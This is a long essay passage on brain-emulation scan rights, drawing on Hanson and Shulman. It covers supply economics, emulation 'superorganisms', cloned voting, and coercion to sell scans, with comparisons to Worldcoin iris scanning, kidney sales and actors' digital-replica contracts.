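A law can bind people who would never join a pact. If it limits each source person to K copies, the expected supply is N × q × K, where N is the number of qualified people and q is the probability that any one of them is willing to sell. With 10,000 qualified people, a probability of 0.001 and a limit of 1,000 copies, about ten people would sell, and the ministry would get about 10,000 copies, or 1% of the million it wanted. In a trade with ten million qualified people, the same limit would allow about ten million copies. The limit wouldn't keep the workforce small in a common trade, but the ministry would need 1,000 different people to reach a million copies, and each could set conditions. The ministry could avoid the limit if it found a country without one.

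### The most that a source person can charge

A source person whose copies are better than anyone else's has some bargaining power, but the next-best willing person limits what she can charge. Suppose her copies produce work worth $105 an hour, his produce work worth $100, both cost the same to run, and he asks for no fee. She can charge at most $5 an hour, even if the law lets her name any price, because above that the buyer would do better with his copies. If he asked for $3, she could charge up to $8, which is her $5 lead plus his fee.

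She could still become extremely rich, since $5 an hour on a million copies working 2,000 hours a year comes to $10 billion. But her refusal would cost the ministry less than 5% of its output, and it could make up the loss by running 50,000 more copies of the other person:

1,050,000 × $100 = 1,000,000 × $105.

Her fee and her veto have the same limit, which is how much worse off the buyer would be without her.

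*People, Practices, and Productivity* (Hoffman and Stanton, 2025) reviews evidence that people in the same role differ substantially and persistently in output. A buyer would gain a lot by copying an excellent worker instead of an average one. But the fee for the best worker's scan depends on the gap between that worker and the next best who is willing to be copied, which is usually much smaller.

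Suppose, as a rough illustration, that people's hourly output in some job follows a bell curve with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $20. The best of eight billion people would produce about $228 an hour, and the second best about $225. If only one person in 1,000 were willing, regardless of skill, the best willing person would still produce about $206. So 99.9% of humanity could refuse, including the most talented person alive, and the ministry would still get about 90% of the output it would have had from the best worker.

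In *Boost For Being Best*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that most such quantities have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, which would widen the gaps at the top. He uses wealth as a guide. Averaged over 11 years, each of the world's five richest people was about 10% richer than the next. If emulations' incomes followed the same pattern, the best worker could afford about six extra minutes of leisure in every hour.

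In one of Hanson's examples, the best family can take 20 extra minutes of leisure a day and the second-best none. If the two form an alliance, agreeing on wages and competing only with the third, they can take 30 and 10 minutes. An alliance therefore makes refusal more expensive for the buyer, but the quality of the best source person outside it caps the increase. An AI system could also set that cap. In the earlier example, one that produced $104 an hour at the same running cost, with no fee, would cut the engineer's limit from $5 to $1.

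### How wages fall and a few families take over

Hanson's contract lawyer has the same problem. She stopped agreeing to new copies of herself once the wage fell below $100,000 a year, but another lawyer's copies kept multiplying until the wage reached $85,000. Nobody violated her right, but her refusal only changed whose copies got the work. Hanson expected many existing lawyers to lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rose.

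He gave io9 a formula for where wages would settle. The wage for a job would equal the cost of an emulation's hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete. With hardware at $80,000 a year and $10 million of training spread over a million copies, the first two parts come to $80,010. Almost everything paid above the hardware cost would come from the third part. One willing person is enough to staff a ministry, but without a willing rival, that person could hold out for much more.

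In a passage quoted on Econlib, *The Age of Em* adds that most of today's extra pay for being clever or healthy would disappear. Skilled workers are expensive now because they are scarce, but even the most skilled emulation could become as plentiful as any other. Employers would then hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than today. The passage assumes that enough emulations are willing to be copied and have not organised to avoid competing.

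How close wages come to the running cost also matters. A reviewer of Hanson's book asked whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%, and thought Hanson hinted at 50%. If subsistence means the $80,000 for hardware, a copy would have $40,000 a year to spare at 50% but only $800 at 1%, which would not let it turn down work for long.

Readers argued with Hanson about this in the comments on Overcoming Bias. Hanson thought a family would pay for a copy's training and marketing and take a share of its wages under an enforceable contract, so the copy couldn't agree to work for the bare cost of its hardware. He expected families without such contracts to go bankrupt because they wouldn't recover their costs.

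One commenter replied that such contracts would still have to be enforced. A copy that must choose between deletion and a wage lower than its contract allows has little to lose by breaking the contract, and a single copy that escapes and undercuts the others can destroy the family's margin. The escaped copy would then found a new family, whose members would earn almost nothing above their running costs. This is the same problem as the one willing seller, but within a family.

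The commenter's argument is strongest where no scan right exists. An escaped copy needs a host and an employer, and under a scan right both would break the law if they dealt with an unlicensed copy. A well-enforced scan right would therefore help a family keep its prices up and strengthen its leaders against any member who wanted to leave and make more copies.

Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most emulations would descend from the few hundred humans who are most productive in the new economy. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he allows for as many as 1,000 scanned brains, each copied billions or even trillions of times, and thinks this would provide all the variety the economy needs. At that number, employers would want scans from only one in eight million living people, and everyone else's right to refuse would go unused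 because they would get no offer.

Hanson suggested in 1994 that copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job if scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing emulation, or if hardware were so cheap that even the earliest emulations ran very fast. Early emulations would then have more experience and a proven record, so employers would have little reason to pay for anyone new. He concluded that delaying the technology would increase inequality, since hardware would be cheaper when the first emulations arrived.

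Hanson applies the same reasoning to workers who never agreed, remarking that copies of one enslaved emulation could fill a whole slave sector. If so, the number of people who escape capture hardly matters. He therefore looks at demand, meaning whether the law permits slavery and whether employers would profit from it. This suggests that rules on what a buyer may do with copies would do more to check concentrated control than rules on who may refuse to supply them.

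### Where one refusal counts

A buyer has far fewer options when it can't replace a person who refuses. If only five people can do a job, nobody else can learn it, and each is willing with probability q = 0.001, the chance that at least one is willing is about 0.5%. If no other willing person can do the work, the source person can also charge up to the work's full value.

Very hard jobs come closest to this. Another commenter on Hanson's post observed that the best worker's advantage over the median worker grows as a job becomes harder, and becomes infinite once more than half the population can't do the job. But this only compares the best worker with the median. A mathematician who can prove what almost nobody else can has a strong veto only if the few others refuse too.

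Some jobs also need many different minds. Hanson thought a large copy family might do badly in trades that depend on creativity, because its members would think too much alike. Suppose a weapons laboratory needs 20 different source people and 10,000 are qualified. If q is 0.001, about ten should accept, and the chance that at least 20 do is only about 0.3%. Refusal is a far stronger check here than when one seller was enough. In contract law, by contrast, Hanson thought many standardised workers might have an advantage, because they could build a common reputation. Police and clerical work are probably closer to contract law than to weapons research, so refusal would probably be a weaker check on a ministry that needs those workers.

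Secret knowledge can also make somebody irreplaceable, like the engineer's colleague who knows how to shut down the power grid. But he could easily lose his veto once a scan of his brain exists. Hanson warned that someone could torture a stolen copy to extract secrets, and that even a credible threat of torture could give the thief great power. The thief might need only one copy for an afternoon, so neither a limit on the number of copies nor a later revocation would help.

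Personal authority is different, because it depends on what other people accept. Soldiers who trust a particular general won't necessarily obey an equally able stranger. They might also refuse a copy of the general that can't prove he authorised it, in which case his right over his scan would be an effective check. But a popular general may want to take power himself. His right would then let him put a copy of himself in every barracks, and it would stop his opponents from running a copy of him to learn his plans.

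In the first years of the technology, few scans would exist, and each source person or heir might have an unusually strong veto. If there were 20 scans and the holders were as reluctant as everyone else, the chance that at least one would accept unlimited copying would be about 2%. But people who volunteer for a scan that destroys their brain are unlikely to be typical. If one in five of them would accept, the chance is

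1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 99%.

Hanson also suggested that many of the first emulations might be of cryonics patients, people whose bodies or brains a company froze after death in the hope of reviving them, if researchers could more easily get legal permission to experiment on them. These patients can't accept or refuse a ministry's offer, so their veto would depend on whoever inherited the decision.

### When the winner becomes the danger

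Suppose the engineer keeps her full right over her scan, never selling it and licensing it carefully. Her copies are so good that they come to do most of the world's engineering. Even though no ruler has captured her, she or her family might then have concentrated control, and they would have acquired it lawfully.

Caplan would not expect doing a large share of the work to bring power. On Econlib, he argued that if humans own most of the assets in Hanson's future, emulations will dominate them no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders. Hanson replied in the comments that controlling emulations isn't always easy, and asked readers to consider how much control shareholders have over public companies today. Ownership would also give limited protection if members of one family staffed the courts and police that enforce it.

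Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) explains how a family of related emulations might become a superorganism, a group whose members are each ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. In practice, this mostly means that they accept deletion.

That willingness gives a family several advantages. Human output varies greatly with tiredness, boredom and distraction, so a family could save the state of one member at their most alert, start a copy of that state whenever a short job came in, and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Emulations who valued their own survival would try to avoid this arrangement.

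The family could also experiment on itself. It could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, use the best as the starting point for training the next generation, and delete the rest to free the hardware. It could try the software equivalent of drugs or brain surgery in the same way. Most alterations would probably leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but the gains from the few that worked would add up over generations.

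Loyalty is the more important advantage for concentrated control. The family could test copies of one saved state with staged temptations and psychological tests, and examine their software directly, until it knew their loyalties. It could then make any number of new copies from that state, all starting with the same loyalties. Experience might change them later, so to keep their motives from drifting, the copies would agree to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced with fresh ones.

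Shared aims would also solve the problem of an escaped copy undercutting its relatives. Members would avoid making too many copies, which would keep prices high without court enforcement. The family could spend the profit on more experiments.

Only a few people would have to agree to such a life, and some might. Shulman mentions the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is the continuity of memories and character, whoever carries them. Someone with that view might regard being deleted and replaced with last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third believed or leaned towards believing that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death for their country.

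Competition would then favour those few. When wages are close to the cost of hardware, a family with even a modest advantage can outbid the others for computers, and emulations who insist on surviving may no longer afford to run. Shulman expects superorganisms to become the majority of emulations in an unregulated market. He thinks competition between countries would have the same effect unless a global authority prevented it.

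Such a family could staff an army, a police force and a civil service with copies of a few tested brain states. Shulman imagines one watcher for each of a country's other residents, and notes that the watchers could uphold a liberal constitution as reliably as a permanent tyranny. In war, a superorganism might accept an attack that destroyed its enemy but killed 90% of its own members, because it could replace them from storage. Bostrom and Shulman later added that such a group could spread across several countries and survive action against it by any one of those countries.

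Shulman also thought that superorganisms might help rivals keep agreements. Two states that distrusted each other could set up joint inspection teams, with copies from each side's family, to check that neither was building forbidden weapons. If the inspectors regularly returned to an earlier saved state, they would forget whatever else they had seen, so each side could admit them without giving away its secrets. The same method could in principle unite many families under one world authority. Shulman saw this as a possible way to escape destructive competition, but it would also concentrate control as completely as possible.

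A scan right would do little to prevent any of this, since the members consent, and it might help the family. The family would not need the law to stop its own members from copying themselves, but outsiders could still steal a copy. A scan right would forbid that, so rivals could not lawfully copy the family's best workers or read a member's mind to learn what the family intended.

### Hanson's reply to Shulman

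Replying in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that shared values make coordination easier but thinks Shulman underestimates their downsides. In both nature and human organisations, the most successful groups enforce much stronger loyalty on a small scale than on a large one. The parts of one brain have more in common than the members of a species, and a team has more in common than a nation. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values also tend to drift apart, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

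He objects in particular to replacing workers with fresh copies of one saved state. Copies that spend years in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge that learning into one mind. A family that keeps returning to a single state must choose the one that does best on average across its tasks, and that state may be much worse than a specialist at each task. Evolution has already made people fairly good team members, so testing for extreme loyalty might also make the chosen workers less mentally agile.

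Hanson thinks emulations could get most of the same gains through property, contracts and trade. Before being copied, a person can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to run. This requires people to keep such bargains peacefully, but not to be devoted to a group. Families would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other families. He concludes that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's, but sees no reason to expect one that covers a whole civilisation.

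This is a good answer to the prediction that superorganisms would take over the economy, but it is less reassuring about power, because a ruler doesn't need to run the whole economy. Guarding a building or watching a street changes slowly and needs little invention, so a ministry doing such work would lose less than a research firm if its staff never learned anything new. Hanson accepts that workers who do a similar range of tasks may all be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that they would find it a bit easier to coordinate. That small advantage may be enough for policing.

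Hanson and Shulman also differ less about deletion than their exchange suggests. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies that end after a short task. He told io9 that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends uses a third of the hardware per hour of work that it would need if it also rested for 16 hours. Hanson's copies accept ending as part of a bargain they made before splitting, whereas Shulman's accept it for the family's sake. An outsider might struggle to tell which of these motives the copies guarding the parliament had.

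Short lives may encourage unity. A passage on Econlib from the book predicts that emulations who make a plan and then split up to carry it out will tend to feel like one person, while copies who openly disagree will feel like different people. Families might therefore discourage open disagreement.

One precaution would be to limit the share of posts in the army, the police and the courts that any one copy family can hold. With a limit of 5%, a conspiracy would need at least 11 families to hold a majority of posts. Unlike a scan right, this limit would apply even if every copy and every source person consented.

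### Votes for copies

A family could also take power through elections. Suppose that a country has 50 million voters, that any copy may vote on the day it starts, and that a heavily compressed copy costs $40 an hour to run. A family that started 51 million copies for an hour each would win every vote, at a cost of

51,000,000 × $40 ≈ $2 billion.

It would not need to run them all at once. With hardware for a million copies, it could start a new million every hour and finish in just over two days. The engineer could pay for this with a fifth of one year's licence fees.

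Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask what we would do if humans could multiply as easily as digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, they argue, governments would surely limit births, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to support each child or to obtain one of a fixed number of permits. If people could produce exact adult duplicates, countries would probably change their constitutions so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". Since we would accept such rules for ourselves, they think it may be fair to apply similar ones to digital minds.

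One proposal is that a person who makes duplicates might have to share one vote with them. If the engineer had 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote, so the engineer would gain no votes by making more. Without a rule like this, democratic principles would entitle a large enough majority of digital minds to control taxes, benefits and the property system. That majority could then change people's rights over their own brain scans.

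Sharing a vote is fair to copies that separated from the engineer yesterday, but it is harder to defend for a copy that has lived apart from her for 30 years and disagrees with her about everything. That copy's opinion would count for a thousandth of a neighbour's. A country could let such copies apply for a full vote after a long separation and limit how many full votes it granted each year. But a patient family could plan ahead by starting copies decades in advance.

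The rule would also need a reliable record of who made each copy. If every copy shared the original's vote, a pirate could run 999 stolen copies of a political opponent and reduce her vote to a thousandth. If only licensed copies shared it, the stolen copies would have no vote, although they had done nothing wrong. To discourage pirates, Bostrom and Shulman propose limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies despite this unfairness. A government could reduce the unfairness by giving freed copies their own vote after a waiting period, as many countries do with immigrants.

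Shulman and Bostrom also suggest protecting humans by mass-producing a large majority of digital voters who live well and want to preserve an arrangement that is good for both groups. Such a majority could protect human property and privileges long after humans had become a small minority. But whoever chose these voters' loyalties would settle every later election, so the choice would have to involve many people who did not trust one another.

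## Economic pressure and coercion to sell

A person's willingness to sell a scan depends partly on their circumstances, and a buyer may be able to worsen those circumstances or simply wait. In the earlier example, a legal limit of 1,000 copies per person left the ministry with about 10,000 copies, because only one in 1,000 of the 10,000 qualified people would accept. If a recession or a threat raised that share to one in ten, the ministry could expect

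10,000 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 copies,

which is everything it wanted, without breaking the limit.

Since scanning destroys the brain, few people would agree to an immediate scan for money, though some might do it to provide for their children. Far more would probably sell permission to scan them after a natural death. They would get the money now and lose nothing while alive, so a small payment might be enough.

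### Poverty and the price of an iris scan

The closest thing to a mass market in body scans is World, formerly Worldcoin, an identity project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Its device, a metal sphere called the Orb, photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code that marks them as a unique human. In many countries, World has given people its own cryptocurrency for signing up. An iris code can't do a person's work, so the comparison with brain scans only covers how people respond when offered money for a permanent record of their body.

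Many people accepted quickly. In Kenya, more than 350,000 registered within a week of Worldcoin's launch, for tokens worth about 7,000 shillings ($50), according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*. By October 2024 the company counted 2.2 million users in Argentina, a third of its total. La Nación's *Soy muy fan del gobierno argentino, dice el hombre detrás de Worldcoin* (2024) put the reward at 25 tokens, worth $60 at that day's price. At least 400,000 residents of São Paulo took about 600 reais ($105) each between November 2024 and February 2025, according to company figures reported in Ferreira and do Carmo's *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025).

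Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gives a worldwide total of about 17.9 million, with roughly 1.1 million, or about 6%, in North America. Poverty alone does not explain North America's small share, because World did not launch fully in the United States until May 2025.

The sellers' motives varied. One woman told Ferreira and do Carmo that she saw a chance to start investing in cryptocurrency. Another had researched the project beforehand and said most people did it for the money. A resident of Heliópolis, one of São Paulo's largest favelas, came for the payment and did not know what the company did. In Thailand, investigators concluded that most of the 1.2 million people scanned came for the tokens and either misunderstood the consent or did not know about it (Department of Special Investigation, *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case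 of World Coin*, 2026).

These accounts do not show how many sellers would have refused if they had been richer. They do suggest that a modest payment can buy agreement from people who have not asked what they are agreeing to, which weakens the idea that thousands of source people would each set conditions. Suppose the ministry looks for its 10,000 licences among people who live on $3 a day. An offer of $1,000, nearly a year's income, might get most of them to sign a standard form, at a total cost of

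10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million.

The ministry would still have to train the copies, and a year of police training for one copy from each scan (2,000 hours at $40 an hour) would add $800 million. Because the sellers are poor, paying for their consent would be a trivial part of the total cost.

### What regulators and courts decided

In May 2025 the High Court of Kenya ruled in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) that World's developer and its partners had collected biometric data unlawfully. They had not registered properly or assessed the risks, and local agents had sometimes accepted the terms on people's behalf. The judge also held that the consent was neither free nor informed, and described the tokens as "luring desperate and poor Kenyans". She ordered the companies to erase the data within seven days. According to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion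 of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026), Kenya's data regulator confirmed the deletion only in January 2026, more than two years after the government had suspended the project.

The judge allowed civil society groups to bring the case although they were not among the people scanned. A law on brain scans would need a similar rule, because the source person would be dead and their copies might be captive.

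Brazil's data protection authority took a narrower approach. In January 2025 it suspended payments for iris scans but still allowed unpaid scans. One of its directors, Miriam Wimmer, reasoned that the more economic pressure a person is under, the more a payment compromises their choice. *Voto Nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (Sabbat, 2025), a later vote in which another director quotes Wimmer's, adds that World had concentrated its scanning sites in outlying districts with many low-income passers-by.

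In March 2025, World then proposed to keep paying people through a separate mini-app that users would have to install themselves. It also proposed changing its legal basis from consent to fraud prevention. Miola (2025), in *Voto Nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, rejected the first proposal because people would still be paid for being scanned. He rejected the second partly because people have a right to revoke consent and might not have that right under another legal basis.

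In May the company offered to pay users for referring friends who then got scanned. The authority's technical staff thought this complied with the ban, but Sabbat objected that the payments would still depend on new scans. The board upheld the ban on 6 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*. A buyer of brain scans would probably try similar schemes, such as giving the seller's brother a well-paid job, so a ban on payment would need an authority willing to judge deals by their substance, not just their form.

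Regulators in three Asian countries acted against World in 2025. Indonesia kept the company suspended in June and told it to delete iris data held on users' phones, according to VOI's *Komdigi Still Closes World Access*. By then World had scanned more than 500,000 people there (Biometric Update, *Regulator presses TFH for details on World biometric data collection in Indonesia*). The Philippine privacy commission ordered a halt in October, arguing that consent obtained with the lure of money "ceases to be a genuine expression of choice" (quoted in Fox Rothschild, *Philippines Data Protection Authority*, 2025). In November, Thailand ordered World to delete its 1.2 million scans from that country (Smalley, *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*, 2025).

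The company disputes the premise of these decisions. Its local operator in the Philippines said it does not store, sell or buy biometric data, and Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025) reported that the operator would ask the commission to reconsider. In Brazil, the company said the Orb sends the encrypted images to the user's own phone and then erases them. If that is accurate, the sellers gave up much less than the word "sale" implies.

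Even so, the regulators in these countries generally intervened after World had scanned hundreds of thousands of people. Deleting an iris code may repair most of the harm if nobody has misused it. If a regulator took as long to act on brain scans, emulations made from them might already be working as a labor force.

### What would help a poor seller

Brazil's rule removes the temptation to sell most directly, but it also denies the $105 to São Paulo residents who understood the deal and wanted the money. The lost payment could be far larger for a brain scan.

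A minimum price would protect the seller's income but would do little to limit a ruler. A floor of $1 million per scan, spread over a million copies, adds one dollar to the cost of each copy. The high price would also make the offer harder for a poor person to refuse. A minimum royalty for every hour a copy works would be more useful, because the total owed grows with the number of copies working. At $5 an hour, the fee in the engineer's example, a million copies would owe $10 billion a year. A government could still pay that out of taxes, and some buyers would hide copies to avoid paying.

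A right to revoke lets people undo a sale they made because they needed money. They can't use it if they must first return money they have already spent, so the law would have to let them keep it. Buyers would then pay less up front and more in instalments, as World did in Brazil, where people received part of the reward after their iris scan and the rest monthly over a year. Instalments suit a revocable licence because the buyer can stop paying when the permission ends. But a family that has come to rely on the monthly payments may be under as much financial pressure not to revoke as it was to sell.

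### Debt and the sale of kidneys

Kidney sales offer better evidence on whether poor sellers benefit. *Economic and Health Consequences of Selling a Kidney in India* (Goyal, Mehta and colleagues, 2002) reports interviews with 305 people in Chennai who had sold a kidney about six years earlier on average. Ninety-six per cent had sold to pay off debts. Buyers had promised them an average of $1,410 but paid $1,070. Average family income had fallen by a third since the operation, the share living below the poverty line had risen from 54% to 71%, and three-quarters were still in debt. Seventy-nine per cent would not recommend selling.

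*A Socioeconomic Survey of Kidney Vendors in Pakistan* (Naqvi et al., 2007) found a similar pattern among 239 sellers. Of these, 69% were bonded labourers, who work for a landlord to pay off a debt, and 88% reported no economic improvement.

Neither study compared sellers with equally indebted people who kept both kidneys, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Sellers also had to remember what they earned years before. India had banned the trade in 1994, so sellers had no legal help when buyers underpaid.

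Iran is an important comparison because it allows payment for kidneys within a regulated system. Zargooshi (2001), in *Quality of Life of Iranian Kidney "Donors"*, surveyed 300 sellers in one city and found that 85% would definitely not sell again. These sellers may not represent the whole country, but the result suggests that legality alone does not prevent regret.

Some of the harm came from surgery and would not apply to someone scanned after death. The debts are more relevant, because a single payment at best cleared what people owed and did not change why they had borrowed. A source person who sold her scan for a lump sum could also end up in debt and have nothing left to sell.

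The possibility of a sale can also change how lenders behave. *Where It Hurts* (1999), by the anthropologist Lawrence Cohen, describes parts of Tamil Nadu where kidney selling had become common and moneylenders pressed harder for repayment because they knew borrowers had a kidney to sell. If scan rights were tradable, a lender could treat every borrower as the owner of a valuable asset, including those who never intended to sell.

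Hanson's review of slavery, published on Overcoming Bias, describes harsher forms of economic coercion. People served as collateral for loans or became slaves when they could not repay, and some sold themselves or their children in hard times. He estimates that about 0.3% of the world's population is enslaved today, mostly through debt bondage.

The most useful rule against this pressure would stop lenders from taking a person's scan right as security or seizing it after a default. The rule would also make credit more expensive for borrowers, and some people with no other asset might get no loan. A ban on outright sales alone would not stop lenders from demanding a long licence instead. A minimum price could backfire, because lenders would then know how much every borrower could raise. Letting people revoke a deal would help only if this did not revive the debt that the deal had cancelled.

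### Whether a ban helps the people it restricts

In *Market-Inalienability* (1987), the legal philosopher Margaret Jane Radin made the best-known case for keeping some things out of markets. She calls something market-inalienable if people may give it away but not sell it, which is how most countries treat kidneys. Inalienability in Calabresi and Melamed's sense also forbids gifts.

Radin argues that some things, such as a person's body, work and relationships, are part of who they are. She thinks that treating them as goods that can be priced and separated from their owner means accepting a poorer idea of what a person is. She also worries that thinking of them in market terms can crowd out other ways of valuing them. If babies had prices, parents who would never sell theirs might still think about how much their child would fetch.

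A brain scan seems an extreme case because it contains the seller's whole personality, but a licence could resemble an employment contract. People already sell their labour, and Radin accepts that work can have a price and still mean more to the worker than the wage. A copy that earns wages and has the right to resign is more like an employee than a kidney for sale. Her objection applies much better to an outright sale, after which the buyer may edit or delete the copies.

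The opposing view is that a ban harms the people it is meant to protect. Radcliffe-Richards and colleagues (1998), in *The Case for Allowing Kidney Sales*, point out that poverty has already left the seller with few choices. Someone who sells a kidney presumably thinks every alternative is worse, so a ban leaves them with one of those alternatives. A government concerned about sellers' ignorance or poverty can inform them of the risks or relieve their poverty instead.

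Radin called this problem a double bind, because allowing the sale may degrade the seller and forbidding it may leave her poorer. Radin did not think a ban was fair unless society also did something about the poverty. In some cases she favoured partial markets, in which sales are allowed but restricted.

Another reply is that an extra option may not always help. In *Imposing Options on People in Poverty* (2014), the philosopher Simon Rippon argues that once people can sell a kidney, others may hold them responsible for not doing so. A landlord or a relative can ask why the rent is late when the tenant has something to sell. The tenant might prefer never to have had the option. Cohen's account of moneylenders suggests that this pressure is real. Rippon's argument does not show that every seller is worse off, since some would gain more from the sale than they suffered from the pressure.

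In the kidney studies, many sellers regretted selling, which counts against the assumption that a sale is usually the best option. This supports the critics of sales, but less than it first appears to, because sellers who misjudged the benefits or were cheated by buyers might have done well with honest advice and full payment.

A restriction on scan sales would also protect people whom a ministry might use the copies to police, so the case for it does not rest only on the seller's welfare. But this wider benefit strengthens the claim that everyone who gains from the restriction should help pay for it. Otherwise the poorest source people would bear the cost of a protection that mainly benefits others.

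Radin's own rule permits gifts, so a loyal supporter could still donate a scan to the ministry, which may need only one. A better rule might forbid all outright transfers, including gifts, but allow short, paid licences with a limit on copies.

### When a job or account depends on a scan

An employer or platform can obtain a scan without buying it, by refusing to deal with people who decline to provide one. World's identity system is a mild example. According to Axios, users can verify themselves with a selfie, a government document or an Orb scan, and each company using the system decides which level it requires. The investment firm VanEck was testing an Orb in its office to verify employees. In October 2026, World launched a version for banks and financial firms, but *World launches World ID suite for banks* (Abrams, 2026) notes that World did not name a bank already using it.

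People can decline an iris scan as long as a selfie is accepted instead. But if most banks and employers required the Orb's iris scan, a person could legally refuse it and still be unable to open an account or get a job. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on consent (2020) recognise this problem in employment, advising that an employee's consent is unlikely to be free because the employee may fear the consequences of refusing.

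A health insurer could similarly offer cover only to customers who agreed to a scan at death. A ban on sales might not apply, because no money changes hands for the scan, and the insurer could easily offset a minimum price with a higher premium. The customer could revoke consent, but might lose the insurance. A rule against making a service or job depend on a scan would address the pressure directly, but customers who don't mind a scan would lose any discount they could have had for accepting it.

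### Actors and their digital replicas

Background actors have already faced a version of this choice. NPR reported in *Movie extras worry they'll be replaced by AI* (2023) that dozens of them had their faces and bodies scanned on the set of the television series *WandaVision*. One of them, Alexandria Rubalcaba, said the production did not tell her how it would use the scan. Extras are easy to replace, so someone who held up filming to negotiate would risk losing that day's work and later jobs.

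Actors had more bargaining power through their union, SAG-AFTRA, which went on strike against the film and television studios for 118 days in 2023, partly over the scanning of actors. The union's chief negotiator said the studios had proposed to scan background actors for one day's pay and use the scans indefinitely. The studios denied this and said their proposal let them use a scan only in the film they had hired the actor for.

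The contract that SAG-AFTRA members ratified in December 2023 requires a studio to get clear consent for a replica and to give a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica. When a replica made with a lead actor's participation performs in the same film, the studio generally pays for the days the actor would have worked in person. The studio also may not count replicas of extras towards the minimum number of extras it must hire, which protects extras other than the one scanned.

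A second agreement, for video games, comes closer to a check on power. Performers struck from July 2024 until June 2025, and the contract they ratified in July 2025 lets them suspend consent for new material from their replicas during a strike. Without that clause, a company could keep producing performances from the strikers' voices. A similar term for scans would let the people who were scanned pause their copies together, so that a ministry could not outlast them by making more copies.

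These agreements are good evidence that a group can win terms its members could not get separately. They took long strikes, which cost performers months of income. The strikes worked because the companies still needed living people, but a ministry that has enough scans may no longer need them.

The contracts also do not fully protect individuals from pressure to consent. Some members opposed the 2023 deal because a producer could still pass over an actor who refused a replica. The agreements do not bind companies outside them, though some states have passed laws that void certain replica clauses.

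Permission to copy one performer can affect others too. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a labour complaint against a subsidiary of Epic Games over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the game *Fortnite*. The family of James Earl Jones, the late actor who made the voice famous, had agreed to its use. The union objected that the company had replaced other performers' work without bargaining first, though it did not dispute the family's right to agree. A union of source people would face this conflict constantly, because any member's licence can take work from all the others.

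### Force by states, captors and relatives

Governments have collected bodily data on a large scale without offering a realistic choice. Human Rights Watch reported in *China: Minority Region Collects DNA from Millions* (2017) that authorities in Xinjiang were gathering DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65. The authorities took some of the samples during free health checks, which nearly 19 million people attended that year. It was unclear whether officials told people that a check-up would also supply the police with DNA. A state could pass a law authorising it to collect brain scans in the same way, and neither a ban on private sales nor a minimum price would prevent this.

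Private captors would have to avoid the law. Bostrom and Shulman compare the piracy of a digital mind to kidnapping and human trafficking. The crimes are similarly serious, but the piracy of a scan is much harder to undo.

If someone forces a woman to sign away her house, a court can cancel the deed and give the house back. If someone forces her to work, the captor must hold her every day, and the exploitation ends when the police free her. A captor who scans her brain kills her and no longer needs her presence. Police who arrive later can free the copies they find, but any other file can supply a new workforce. Suppose that the captor has sent 20 backups to different places, and that investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find all 20 is

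0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

So even very good police work would probably leave the captor's associates with a usable scan.

A copy could suffer this without knowing it. Its host might pause it on Friday, duplicate its file and restart it on Monday, claiming the pause was for maintenance. A three-petabyte file takes about 67 hours to transfer at 100 gigabits per second. The copy that wakes on Monday may be free to leave, but its duplicate wakes in the captor's data centre and would have to be rescued separately.

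The Philippine regulator said that an iris, unlike a password, cannot be replaced once someone has misused its record, according to Hogan Lovells' *Philippines orders halt to biometric data collection by global identity platform*. A leaked brain scan is worse in one respect, because each new copy made from it is another victim.

A ban on outright sales would help a little, because a captor could no longer use a forced contract to pass off a permanent transfer as lawful. The captor could still force the victim to sign a short licence. A minimum price could make matters worse, since the captor or a relative could take the money. If a freed copy or a representative revoked a licence, honest licensees would stop using the copies, but a captor would ignore the revocation.

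Relatives may be the hardest to guard against, because they can apply pressure without an obvious threat and might inherit the fee. The United Kingdom has a partial solution for living organ donation: before a transplant can go ahead, an independent assessor interviews the donor, including alone, to check for signs of pressure or payment. Lawmakers could require two such interviews some months apart before any scan. Sellers who aren't being coerced would also have to wait for their money, which would be hardest on someone about to lose a home. Parents should not be able to authorise a healthy child's scan, whatever the interviews find.

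All these checks have to happen before the scan. Slicing and imaging a human brain requires a large, expensive facility, so a government could license the facilities and require proof that each source person had passed the interviews. But duplicating a running copy needs only storage and a network connection, and an inspector at the scanning facility would not see it.

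## Waivers signed before the scan

An interview before the scan can reveal that a relative is threatening the engineer, but it protects only her. She will be dead before anyone carries out the contract she signs, and her copies will live under its terms. The advance waiver is therefore the hardest case for a scan right, because a court that enforces it may bind people who had no say, while refusing to enforce it overrides the only person who could have decided beforehand.

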